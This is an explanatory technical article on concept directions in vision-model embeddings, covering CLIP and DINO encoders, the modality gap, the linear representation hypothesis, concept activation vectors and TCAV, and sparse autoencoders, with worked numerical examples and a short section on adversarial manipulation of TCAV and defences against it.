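# Concept directions in vision models and how they compare with explanations in words

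## Image embeddings, concepts and the idea of a direction

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and computes an output such as a category or a match with a caption. Nearly all vision models first turn the image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute the output from it. Researchers have found that many human concepts, such as "striped" or "on water", correspond roughly to directions in the space of embeddings. Shifting an embedding along the "striped" direction makes it more like the embedding of a stripier image. Researchers can describe what a model relies on with either a concept direction or a sentence in ordinary language, but the two descriptions do not always agree.

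A classifier trained to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds could score well by detecting water and ignoring the bird, because people mostly photograph ducks on or near water and woodpeckers among trees. Testing it on more photographs of the same sort would not reveal this, but testing it on a photograph of a duck on a lawn might.

### From image to score

The classifier consists of an encoder, which computes the embedding from the pixels, and a classifier head, which computes the category from the embedding. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, write this as ŷ = g(f(x)), where x is the image, f the encoder, g the head and ŷ the predicted category. The encoder does most of the computation. The head is often a single layer that computes one score per category and picks the highest.

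Embeddings are long lists of numbers. The largest version of DINOv2, a widely used encoder, produces embeddings of 1,536 numbers, and the largest DINOv3 produces embeddings of 4,096, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025). Both are vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and compute an embedding for each patch and one for the whole image.

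The dot product measures how much of a direction an embedding contains. It is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the direction for water were d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. An image of a duck on a lake with embedding z = (2, 1) gives z · d = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. An image of a heron in a field with embedding (1, −0.5) gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The dot product is the length of the embedding's projection, or shadow, on the direction. Dividing it by the embedding's length gives the cosine, which runs from −1 to 1. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, define the strength of a concept in an image as this cosine and mention the projection as an alternative. The two measures may rank images differently because embeddings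 differ in length.

A one-layer head uses the same operation. Its score for "waterbird" is w · z + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Adding an amount α of direction d to the embedding z therefore changes the score by exactly α(w · d). If w and d are at right angles, the score does not change. This formula does not apply to a direction in an earlier layer, because the later layers are not linear, so one has to run the model to measure the change.

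### Where embeddings come from

The information in an embedding depends on the encoder's training. A supervised vision transformer learns from images that people have sorted into categories, so training mostly optimizes its embeddings to separate those categories.

DINOv2 and DINOv3, both from Meta, learn from images alone. Training uses two versions of the network. The "student" receives a crop of an image, or a copy with patches masked out, and learns to reproduce the embedding that the "teacher" computes from the full view. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), DINOv3 learned from 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a version with about 7 billion parameters, compressed it into smaller ones, and showed that small heads on top of a frozen encoder can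 handle quite different tasks. This is convenient for studying concept directions because many applications share one embedding space.

CLIP, from OpenAI, and SigLIP, from Google, learn from images paired with captions. Each has an image encoder and a text encoder that output lists of numbers of the same length, and training makes the lists for an image and its own caption more similar. CLIP is trained to pick the right caption for each image from all the captions in a batch, and the right image for each caption. SigLIP is instead trained to decide separately, for each combination of image and caption, whether the two match. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) kept that yes-or-no training, added captioning and DINO-style self-teaching, and used 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages.

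Models trained this way can classify images without a trained head. One embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a duck" for every category and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the image's. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, Tschannen and colleagues list 68.3% accuracy for CLIP, 76.2% for SigLIP and 78.2% for SigLIP 2, at the same model size and image resolution. The text encoder can also produce concept directions without labelled photographs, by turning a phrase such as "water in the background" into a vector. DINO encoders learn without text, so they can't do this by default, although Siméoni and colleagues aligned DINOv3 with text after its main training. For ordinary classifiers, Canizales and colleagues fit a linear map from the classifier's embedding space to CLIP's and another back, and look up the concepts in CLIP.

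### The gap between images and captions

Images and text embedded in the same space can still occupy separate regions of it. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions with CLIP and found that the two sets formed entirely separate clouds. All the embeddings have length one, and the centres of the clouds are 0.82 apart. For comparison, two vectors of length one at right angles are 1.41 apart. They named this separation the modality gap, and newer models have not closed it. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, measured gaps of 0.82 for CLIP, 1.04 for SigLIP and 1.05 for SigLIP 2 on photographs and captions from the same collection, COCO.

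The gap between image and text embeddings can arise without any difference between pictures and words. Liang and colleagues found it in models with random weights, because an untrained network squeezes all its outputs into a narrow cone and two networks produce two different cones. Training then fails to bring the cones together. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, removed this initial separation by giving two encoders identical initial weights and showing both of them altered copies of the same handwritten digits. The two sets of embeddings coincided at first, but with CLIP's training objective they separated almost at once if the "temperature", a setting that controls how sharply training penalises near misses, was low. CLIP's own temperature settles at a low value.

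*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) explains why the modality gap does not close later in training. The training objective is almost perfectly satisfied once every image lies closer to its own caption than to any other caption, and the absolute distance between them hardly matters.

The gap does only limited damage to concept directions. If it adds one constant vector g to every image embedding, the dot product with a text-derived direction t becomes (z + g) · t = z · t + g · t, so every image's reading moves by the same amount. The ranking of photographs from least to most watery stays the same, but a reading of zero is no longer meaningful. Subtracting the average image embedding from the images and the average text embedding from the texts corrects this, and Canizales and colleagues do so before they compute concept strengths. However, a constant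 shift explains most of the gap, not all of it. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that some directions are active only for images and others only for text, and that the mismatch between image and text embeddings disappears fully only when these directions are removed too. Removing them did not harm the matching of images to captions.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent a concept as a direction in embedding space rather than as a more complicated region. The hypothesis has several versions.

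Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularised the term in machine learning with *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ and the network represents several features at once as the weighted sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i. The computation that gets from pixels to a feature such as "there is water here" can be arbitrarily complicated, because only the last step, from features to embedding, has to be linear. They find linear representations plausible because networks consist largely of linear operations, so a later layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature is represented as a direction.

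Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, state a version that one can test on pairs of images. Let x and x′ be identical except in one concept, say the same duck on grass and on water. An encoder f represents the change linearly if there is one fixed vector v such that for every pair of this kind

f(x′) − f(x) = αv

for some number α. The size of the step may differ from pair to pair, but its line may not. A stronger version also demands the same step every time.

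The researchers tested this on 46 encoders and ten families of concepts. Real photographs rarely come in perfect pairs, so within each kind of image (kitchens, carpets, rooms) they matched clean examples to dirty ones whose embeddings were as close as possible. They then measured the cosine between each pair's embedding difference and the average of the other pairs' differences, and compared the result with randomly chosen pairs. Within one kind of image, the differences aligned better than chance in 99.1% of tests. When a direction estimated on one kind was applied to another, it beat chance in only 52.2% of tests. For the change from dry to wet, which is closest to the waterbird case, that figure was 18.3%.

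Beating chance is a low bar, because a direction can do so and still transfer weakly between kinds of image. For the change from two to three, one CLIP model beat chance for every combination of dots, fingers, digits and spheres, while a supervised transformer failed in 8 of 12. But CLIP's cosine similarities were only 0.08 to 0.29 between different kinds of image, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within the same kind. The hypothesis therefore holds up well within one kind of image, but rather weakly as a claim about concepts in general. For example, a direction extracted from photographs of lakes may apply only to lakes.

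How much weight such results deserve depends on what the linear representation hypothesis is meant to rule out. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some features that way. The strong form is false, since researchers have found features that networks represent as circles and other curved shapes. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues prefer claims about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset, which can be refuted. An example is the claim that a linear function of a particular classifier's embedding predicts whether each photograph in a given set contains water, with at most 5% error.

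Even then, "direction" is ambiguous. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the word can mean a displacement (what to add to an embedding to get more water), a probe (the weights of a linear function that reads off the amount of water) or a term in a sum like the one above. Software stores all three as lists of numbers of the same length, which makes them easy to confuse. If we multiply the first number of every embedding by ten and adjust the head to keep the model's outputs the same, the first entry of a displacement grows tenfold while the first entry of a probe shrinks tenfold. A displacement and a probe that pointed the same way now point different ways, although the model behaves identically. A probe that measures water well is therefore not necessarily the right displacement for adding more water.

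### Why single neurons are hard to read

The simplest arrangement would give each concept its own number in the list, so that number 812, for example, would represent water. Some neurons, the units that produce these numbers, do work this way. Elhage and colleagues cite curve detectors in the early layers of an image classifier. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity.

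Superposition is the leading proposed explanation for why a single neuron often responds to many features. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. If a little interference between features is acceptable, a network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons, and each neuron must then help represent many of them. This works if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active in any one image, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

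Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. If one feature in the pentagon is active at strength 1, the dot products with the other four directions should be zero. Instead, they are 0.31 for the two neighbours, 72 degrees away, and −0.81 for the two far corners. Subtracting a small constant and setting negative results to zero removes all four errors. When two or three features are active together, the errors add up and this filter begins to fail.

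That demonstration used a toy model, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far it carries over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the directions a network learns need not line up with its individual neurons, and that this mismatch alone is enough to make one neuron respond to a mixture. Whether or not superposition is the cause, the practical advice is to look for directions rather than neurons. Researchers with labelled photographs can search for the direction of a chosen concept. Without labels, they can find candidate directions using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

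### Directions, labels and explanations

Suppose the search produces a direction in the waterbird classifier, and someone names it "water". The direction is a list of numbers. The label "water" is a person's or a language model's summary of what the direction responds to. A written explanation, such as "The classifier assigns birds to the waterbird class when there is water behind them", is a claim about the behaviour of the whole model. People easily move from the direction to the label and from the label to the explanation, but each step can introduce an error. If the direction responds to large areas of blue, the label is wrong, though the direction is still worth studying. If the label is right but the classifier's head gives the direction no weight, the written explanation is false.

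An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes, and plausible if it convinces a reader. For a photograph of a duck on a lake, "The model recognised the webbed feet and the flat bill" is very plausible, but it is unfaithful if the score comes from the lake. A faithful explanation can also sound absurd, for example if the score depends on a photographer's watermark.

One can ask whether an embedding contains information about water, whether a given direction tracks water, and whether the model uses it. An embedding may contain the information along a different direction. It may also contain information that doesn't affect the output, which is why Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation from its use. A linear probe that predicts water accurately is evidence only of formation. To show use, one has to change the embedding and observe the output.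 *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), a study of models that recognise individual animals, also treats such intervention as the stronger test.

But an intervention can mislead if its direction is estimated badly. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the first for the amount of water and the second for how much the bird is shaped like a waterbird. The classifier's head uses only shape, with weights w = (0, 1). An experimenter estimates a water direction by subtracting the average embedding of photographs without water from the average of those with it. Because ducks gather on lakes, the two averages differ in both numbers, say by 0.8 in water and 0.6 in shape, giving the estimate d = (0.8, 0.6). Adding d to an embedding raises the waterbird score by w · d = 0.6, so the experimenter wrongly concludes that the classifier relies on the background. Adding the true water direction,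 (1, 0), would not have changed the score. Using photographs in which ducks and woodpeckers each appear equally often with and without water would have removed the shape component from the estimate.

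## Finding a concept direction from labelled images

Anyone with photographs labelled as showing water or not can quickly compute a candidate direction for water. One takes the encoder's embeddings of the photographs at some layer and computes a vector that points from the embeddings without water towards those with it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) called such a vector a concept activation vector (CAV) and used it to test whether image classifiers rely on concepts such as stripes. There are now many formulas for CAVs. Different formulas tend to produce CAVs that classify the same new photographs as containing water, but these CAVs can point in different directions, and some uses of a CAV depend on getting the direction right.

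### Five formulas

Write z for an embedding and y for its label, which is 1 with the concept and 0 without. Let m₁ be the average embedding of the photographs with the concept and m₀ the average of those without. The simplest CAV is the difference in means:

v = m₁ − m₀

Kim and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier and used its weights. The classifier computes v · z + c, where c is a constant, and predicts the concept when the result is positive. The vector v then stands at right angles to the boundary between the two groups. Logistic regression turns the result into a probability,

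P(y = 1 | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v · z + c)))

and picks the v and c that make the actual labels most probable. A linear support vector machine (SVM) writes the labels as t = 1 and t = −1 and minimises

average of max(0, 1 − t(v · z + c)) + λ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and λ sets how heavily to penalise length. A photograph that lies on the right side of the boundary by a wide enough margin adds nothing to the first term. The remaining photographs, the "support vectors", determine the direction.

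Two more recent formulas need no classifier. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed the pattern-CAV:

v = Cov(z, y) / Var(y)

This predicts each number in the embedding from the label, whereas a classifier predicts the label from the embedding. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, start from the average embedding of the concept photographs and subtract m, the average over all photographs in both groups:

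v = m₁ − m

For a yes-or-no label, both formulas give the same direction as the difference in means. Let p be the share of photographs with the concept, so that m = pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀. FastCAV then becomes

m₁ − m = (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

The covariance is the average of z times y, minus the product of their averages:

Cov(z, y) = pm₁ − pm = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

The label y is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the rest, so Var(y) = p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of images with the concept. Pahde and colleagues proved that the pattern-CAV is therefore exactly m₁ − m₀, the mean activation of images with the concept minus the mean activation of those without it. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed that FastCAV has the same direction but a different length. Rescaling both vectors to length one makes them identical.

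Classifiers generally give a different direction from the difference in means. Least-squares regression, the easiest case to write down, gives C⁻¹Cov(z, y), where C is the covariance matrix of the embedding. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on long vectors and gives (C + λI)⁻¹Cov(z, y), where I is the identity matrix. When λ is large, C has little effect and the result again points along the difference in means, as Schnoor and colleagues also show. Changing λ can therefore move a CAV from one family to the other.

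On real networks, the two families give fairly similar results. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with the SVM using 60 photographs of each concept, such as "striped" or "polka-dotted", and 60 random ones. On the seven networks where both methods finished, their average accuracies on new photographs differed by at most 3 percentage points. The average cosine between the two vectors was 0.81 to 0.90, an angle of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. FastCAV was about 46 times faster. For individual concepts, one method sometimes did much worse than the other. At one layer of a vision transformer, the SVM reached 95% accuracy for a concept and FastCAV only 55%. The gap exceeded 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the CAVs, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of those cases.

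The SVM's direction stays close to the difference in means partly because embeddings have so many dimensions. In one layer of the classifier ResNet50, where embeddings have 100,352 dimensions, 77% of the concept photographs and 98% of the random ones were support vectors, so the SVM used most of the data, much as an average does. With that many dimensions, a linear classifier can perfectly separate almost any two sets of 60 photographs, even two random sets, so its accuracy is informative only on photographs it wasn't trained on.

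There is no fixed rule for how many photographs to use. Kim and colleagues sometimes used 30, and Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 per group where possible. In that benchmark, the linear SVM ranks first at separating images with a concept from images without it.

### Reading a concept and writing it

The formulas can give different directions for the same photographs. In a small example, each embedding has two numbers, z = (b, w), where b is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and w is 1 with water and −1 without. For each number, 1 and −1 are equally common, and b and w agree in 80% of the photographs. The average of b is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 among photographs with water and −0.6 among those without. The difference in means for water is therefore (1.2, 2), which is 31 degrees from the true water direction,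 (0, 1), towards bird type. Least-squares regression gives exactly (0, 1), because w alone predicts the label perfectly. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives a direction 20 degrees from the true one, also towards bird type.

It would be a mistake to conclude that regression is always safer. Let the embedding instead mix water with a distractor n, say the brightness of the photograph, which is unrelated to water:

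z = (w + n, n)

Adding water at constant brightness changes only the first number, so the concept lies along (1, 0). The difference in means gives this direction because average brightness is the same in both groups. Regression gives (1, −1) because subtracting the second number from the first recovers w exactly.

Both answers are correct, but for different purposes. Reading an embedding with (1, −1) gives exactly the amount of water, w, while (1, 0) gives w + n, so bright photographs register as watery. To write water into an embedding, one should add (1, 0), because adding (1, −1) would raise water by two units and lower brightness by one. If a classifier head used only brightness, with weights (0, 1), adding (1, −1) would lower its score by 1, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that water counts against the class. The best direction for reading a concept (a probe) can thus differ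 from the best one for writing it (a displacement). Here the difference arises from the data, without any rescaling of the embedding.

Pahde and colleagues checked which formula finds the writing direction in trained networks. They stamped timestamps onto photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped the parts of computer-generated birds, so that each image had a second version that differed only in the concept. The difference between the two versions' embeddings gives the true direction. On all three datasets and at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, the pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction than the SVM's vector was. The SVM was better at separating images with the concept from those without it, so Pahde and colleagues say classifier weights may be the better choice when one only wants to detect a concept.

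Correcting a model with a more accurate direction can reduce its accuracy on clean images more. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned ResNet-18, another image classifier, with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp direction. When every test image carried a timestamp, accuracy rose from 54% to 73% with the pattern-CAV and to 59% with the SVM's vector. On clean images, accuracy fell from 84% to 76% with the pattern-CAV and to 82% with the SVM's vector.

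If reading and writing need different directions, one can look for both. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, do this for the embeddings of image patches. Their starting point is the model

z = αs + βd

where s is the writing (or "encoding") direction of the concept, α the amount of the concept in the patch, d a distractor direction and β its amount. A good reading (or "decoding") direction r ignores the distractor and registers the concept at full strength, so r · d = 0 and r · s = 1. It follows that r · z = α. In the brightness example s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1), and r = (1, −1) meets both conditions. Given r, one can estimate s as Cov(z, r · z) / Var(r · z), which is the pattern-CAV formula with the reading in place of the label.

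Doumanoglou and colleagues learn the pairs of reading and writing directions without labels. They group patch embeddings by direction to get the reading directions and estimate a writing direction for each. An extra training term links uncertainty about a concept to uncertainty in the network's prediction, which favours concepts that the network uses. On synthetic data, the method recovered the true pairs.

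The pairs also make possible a new kind of explanation that needs both directions. The contribution of the sky in one patch to a prediction is the amount of sky in the patch, measured with the reading direction, multiplied by the effect of the writing direction on the class.

The covariance formula works only if the distractor is independent of the concept. In the first example, where birds and water are correlated, it turns the perfect reading direction (0, 1) into the writing direction (0.6, 1), again 31 degrees off. For correlated concepts, balancing the photographs is more reliable, as with the ducks and woodpeckers earlier.

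### Testing with CAVs

Kim and colleagues developed CAVs for a method called Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, which estimates whether a concept affects a classifier's score for a class. To test whether stripes matter for zebras, one first computes a CAV v for stripes at some layer. For each zebra photograph x with embedding z, one then computes the sensitivity

S(x) = ∇gₖ(z) · v

where gₖ is the part of the network that turns the embedding into the score for class k, here "zebra". The gradient ∇gₖ lists how fast the score changes with each number in the embedding, so S(x) is the rate at which the score changes as one moves the embedding along v. Mathematicians call this a directional derivative. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. A score near 1 means that a little more of the direction nearly always raises the zebra score, a score near 0 that it nearly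 always lowers it, and 0.5 that it has no consistent effect.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S(x) for each photograph, so a concept with a tiny but consistently positive effect scores 1. The score is also of little use at the last layer of a network with a one-layer head, because the gradient there is the same list of weights for every photograph. This makes S(x) the same for every photograph, so the score can only be 0 or 1. The method is more informative at earlier layers.

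Any two sets of images, even random ones, produce a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, each time with a new batch of random photographs as the negatives. They accept a result only if a t-test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In their experiments, this test filtered out a spurious finding that dots matter for zebras. A common variant also computes CAVs for sets of random images and requires the concept's scores to differ from the random sets' scores.

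They also tested TCAV where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They wrote captions such as "cab" onto photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. They then used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to estimate how much it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched these estimates. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, while their reliance on it for cucumbers depended on how reliable the captions were. In a separate test, 50 people looked at heat maps of the important pixels for two of the networks. They identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

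The significance test does not detect a tilted CAV. If the head uses only bird type, the difference-in-means CAV for water, (1.2, 2), still gives a positive sensitivity for every photograph. The TCAV score is therefore 1, and it stays at 1 in nearly every repetition because the tilt comes from the concept photographs and their labels, not from chance.

Pahde and colleagues found related errors on synthetic birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the wing. Because the networks could only use that part to identify the class, its score should be far from 0.5. The score was as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks with the pattern-CAV, but fell short in two of them with classifier weights.

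### Negatives and layers

A CAV always describes a contrast, so it depends on the negatives as much as on the concept photographs. With lakes as the concept and random photographs as negatives, many of them taken indoors, part of the resulting direction will stand for "outdoors". Using meadows as negatives removes that part, but the direction then also points away from grass. Schnoor and colleagues make this precise by treating the CAV as a random vector. If the two populations have mean embeddings μ₁ and μ₀ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₀, and one draws n₁ and n₀ photographs from them, the difference in means has

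mean μ₁ − μ₀ and covariance Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₀/n₀

Using more photographs shrinks the covariance, but the mean still depends on the choice of negatives, which they call "rather arbitrary". Kim and colleagues addressed this with the relative CAV, which contrasts a concept with named alternatives, such as stripes with dots and meshes. This makes the contrast explicit, but the resulting direction no longer describes stripes in general.

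The direction also changes from layer to layer. Kim and colleagues could read colours at every layer of a network, whereas objects became easier to read in the later ones. When Schmalwasser and colleagues ranked textures by how early and how well ResNet50 learned them, "wave" came first in the first block of layers and 32nd in the last. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports, from earlier studies, that the direction can also depend on where in the image the concept appears, and that different photograph collections can give quite dissimilar CAVs for the same concept. It therefore helps to test several layers and collections, and to limit any claim about the concept to those where it holds.

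### Noise between runs

Repeating the calculation with new random photographs gives a different CAV. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' comparison, the average cosine between repeated vectors for the same concept was 0.22 to 0.45 for the SVM, depending on the network, and 0.60 to 0.83 for FastCAV. Some of the SVM's instability came from randomness in its training procedure.

Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept photographs fixed and varied the number of random ones, N, from 10 to 300. The variance of the CAV fell roughly as 1/N, but the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling. They attribute this to borderline photographs. If a zebra photograph's true sensitivity to stripes is zero, its estimated sensitivity is positive about half the time, however small the error, so whether the photograph counts towards the score remains random.

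To get a stable direction, they therefore recommend using the difference in means with as many random photographs as possible. To get a stable TCAV score, they recommend splitting the random photographs into several batches, computing a CAV and a score for each, and averaging the scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of batches.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree with splitting. They prefer to compute one CAV from all the photographs and to replace each yes-or-no vote with

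Φ(κS(x)/τ)

where τ is the standard deviation of S(x) due to the random choice of photographs, κ controls the sharpness, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With κ = 1 and normally distributed errors, the vote equals the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, if one had no prior expectation either way. For example, if τ is 0.05, a sensitivity of 0.02 counts as 0.66 instead of 1, while a sensitivity of 0.2 counts as almost exactly 1.

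The two recommendations conflict less than it seems, because averaging yes-or-no votes over several noisy CAVs also smooths them. Under their assumptions, Schnoor and colleagues prove that a suitable κ makes the smooth score equal to the expected result of splitting, given the CAV from all the photographs. For a single photograph, this cuts the variance by about a third, so the smooth score looks like the better choice where one can estimate τ. But neither approach corrects a tilt. In the example with birds and water, adding photographs brings the difference in means closer to (1.2, 2), which is the wrong answer.

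### Concepts that occur together

When concepts are correlated, their CAVs can become similar. In the same example, the difference in means is (1.2, 2) for water and (2, 1.2) for bird type. The cosine between them is 0.88, although the true directions are at right angles. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports the same pattern in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" often appear together and have very similar CAVs.

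*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) proposes fitting all the CAVs jointly, with a penalty when the cosine between any two of them differs from zero. With a weight of zero, the penalty has no effect, and a very high weight is likely to produce random directions at right angles that no longer track their concepts.

Even a moderate penalty assumes that the network stores the concepts at right angles. This is true in the example with birds and water, but need not be in general. Kim and colleagues consider it natural for related concepts, such as brown and black hair, to have CAVs that are far from perpendicular. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, five features shared two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon, so they could not all be at right angles to each other. Balanced photographs avoid this assumption, but they may be hard to find for concepts like smiling and high cheekbones.

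### Manipulation

Someone who wants to make a classifier look better or worse than it is can also interfere with the CAV. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) subtly altered the concept photographs to move their embeddings towards those of other images, without changing the classifier. TCAV then no longer showed that stripes matter for zebras, and it wrongly indicated that corgis matter for honeycombs. Alterations made for one network also misled TCAV on two others with different architectures, so an attacker may not need access to the network under study.

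In their 2025 work on CAVs as random vectors, Schnoor and colleagues examined a worst case in which an attacker manipulates the CAV directly. They chose a sign for each target class and optimised the CAV so that most of that class's sensitivities had that sign, which pushes the TCAV scores of those classes towards 0 or 1.

Wenkmann and Garreau describe one defence: adding small adversarial changes to the concept photographs while fitting the CAV, which makes the vector more stable. Brown and Kvinge conclude that in safety-critical uses the interpretation process needs protection as well as the model. An easy precaution is to recompute the CAV from a second set of photographs, collected independently of the first. A large disagreement would be a reason not to trust either result yet, though it wouldn't prove an attack, since results from collections nobody has tampered with can differ too.

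## Finding concept directions without labels

To compute a CAV, someone has to choose the concept in advance and collect photographs of it. People are therefore unlikely to compute a CAV for a photographer's watermark unless they already suspect that the classifier relies on it. Unsupervised methods start from the embeddings of many unlabelled photographs and look for a dictionary, a set of directions from which they can rebuild every embedding. People then inspect the photographs whose embeddings contain the most of each direction and decide what it stands for, if anything. Two runs on the same data can produce quite different dictionaries, so it is unclear how much the directions reflect the model rather than the method.

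### One problem with different constraints

Put the embeddings of all the photographs into a matrix Z, with one embedding per row. Let D be the dictionary, with one direction per row, and let A record how much of each direction each photograph contains. The task is to choose A and D so that

Z ≈ AD

with the smallest total squared error. For a single photograph this means z ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, a weighted sum of directions. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) recast the existing methods for extracting concepts as versions of this problem, known as dictionary learning. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), the unsupervised methods "only differ in their constraints".

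ACE, a method from 2019, cuts photographs into segments and clusters the segments' embeddings with the k-means algorithm. Each row of A in the equation then has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and each direction is the centre of a cluster. A segment that shows a duck and some water can belong to a duck cluster, a water cluster or a duck-on-water cluster, but ACE cannot describe it as duck plus water.

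Principal component analysis (PCA) allows such sums but requires the directions to be at right angles to each other. It therefore cannot find more directions than the embedding has numbers, so it cannot recover features in superposition. It also allows negative amounts of a direction, such as −0.7, which are hard to interpret as something a photograph contains.

CRAFT, from 2023, uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), in which neither A nor D may contain negative numbers. Parts can only be added together, which suits descriptions such as "a duck and some water". NMF works only on embeddings without negative numbers. Many layers of older convolutional networks produce such embeddings, but vision transformers generally do not. For those, researchers use semi-NMF, which lets the directions contain negative numbers, or convex NMF, which builds each direction as a weighted average of real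 embeddings.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use a small network to compute A and allow only a few non-zero entries per row. The dictionary can have many more directions than the embedding has dimensions. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with semi-NMF and convex NMF on four vision models and found that SAEs reconstructed the embeddings better at the same sparsity. SAEs also train in small batches, which matters because one pass of ImageNet through DINOv2 yields over 250 million patch embeddings.

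### How an SAE computes its latents

The basic SAE has two steps. The encoder computes the activations of the latents, and the decoder turns them back into an embedding:

a = ReLU(Wz + b)

ẑ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ + c

Here W, b and c are learned weights and constants, m is the number of latents, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent has a reading direction, its row of W, and a writing direction, dᵢ. Training minimises

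‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second, the L1 penalty, favours small activations and zeros.

Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the SAE has three latents of length one: water, d₁ = (1, 0); waterbird, d₂ = (0, 1); and forest, d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). Let the reading directions equal the writing directions, let every entry of b be −0.1, and let c be zero. A photograph of a duck on a lake has the embedding z = (1.5, 0.6). The encoder computes

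- water: 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4
- waterbird: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5
- forest: −0.9 − 0.48 − 0.1 = −1.48, which ReLU sets to 0

The reconstruction is 1.4d₁ + 0.5d₂ = (1.4, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.02. A forest photograph with z = (−0.6, −0.8) activates only the forest latent, at 0.9, for a reconstruction of (−0.54, −0.72). Two numbers can represent three concepts here because the forest latent is not active together with the other two.

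The penalty makes both reconstructions slightly too small. With λ = 0.2, the loss for the duck photograph is 0.02 + 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.40. Removing the −0.1 would make the reconstruction perfect but raise the loss to 0.2 × 2.1 = 0.42. This effect, which researchers call shrinkage, weakens every activation and can reduce those of faint concepts to zero.

Three variants avoid shrinkage by choosing the active latents differently. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations at their full size and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no L1 penalty. With k = 1, the duck photograph above would keep only water, at 1.5. The drawback of TopK is that it gives a photograph of clear sky as many latents as one of a crowded market. BatchTopK keeps the k × B largest activations in a batch of B photographs, so the market can use more latents than the sky as long as the average is k. After training, BatchTopK uses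 a fixed threshold instead. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and leaves any activation above it unchanged.

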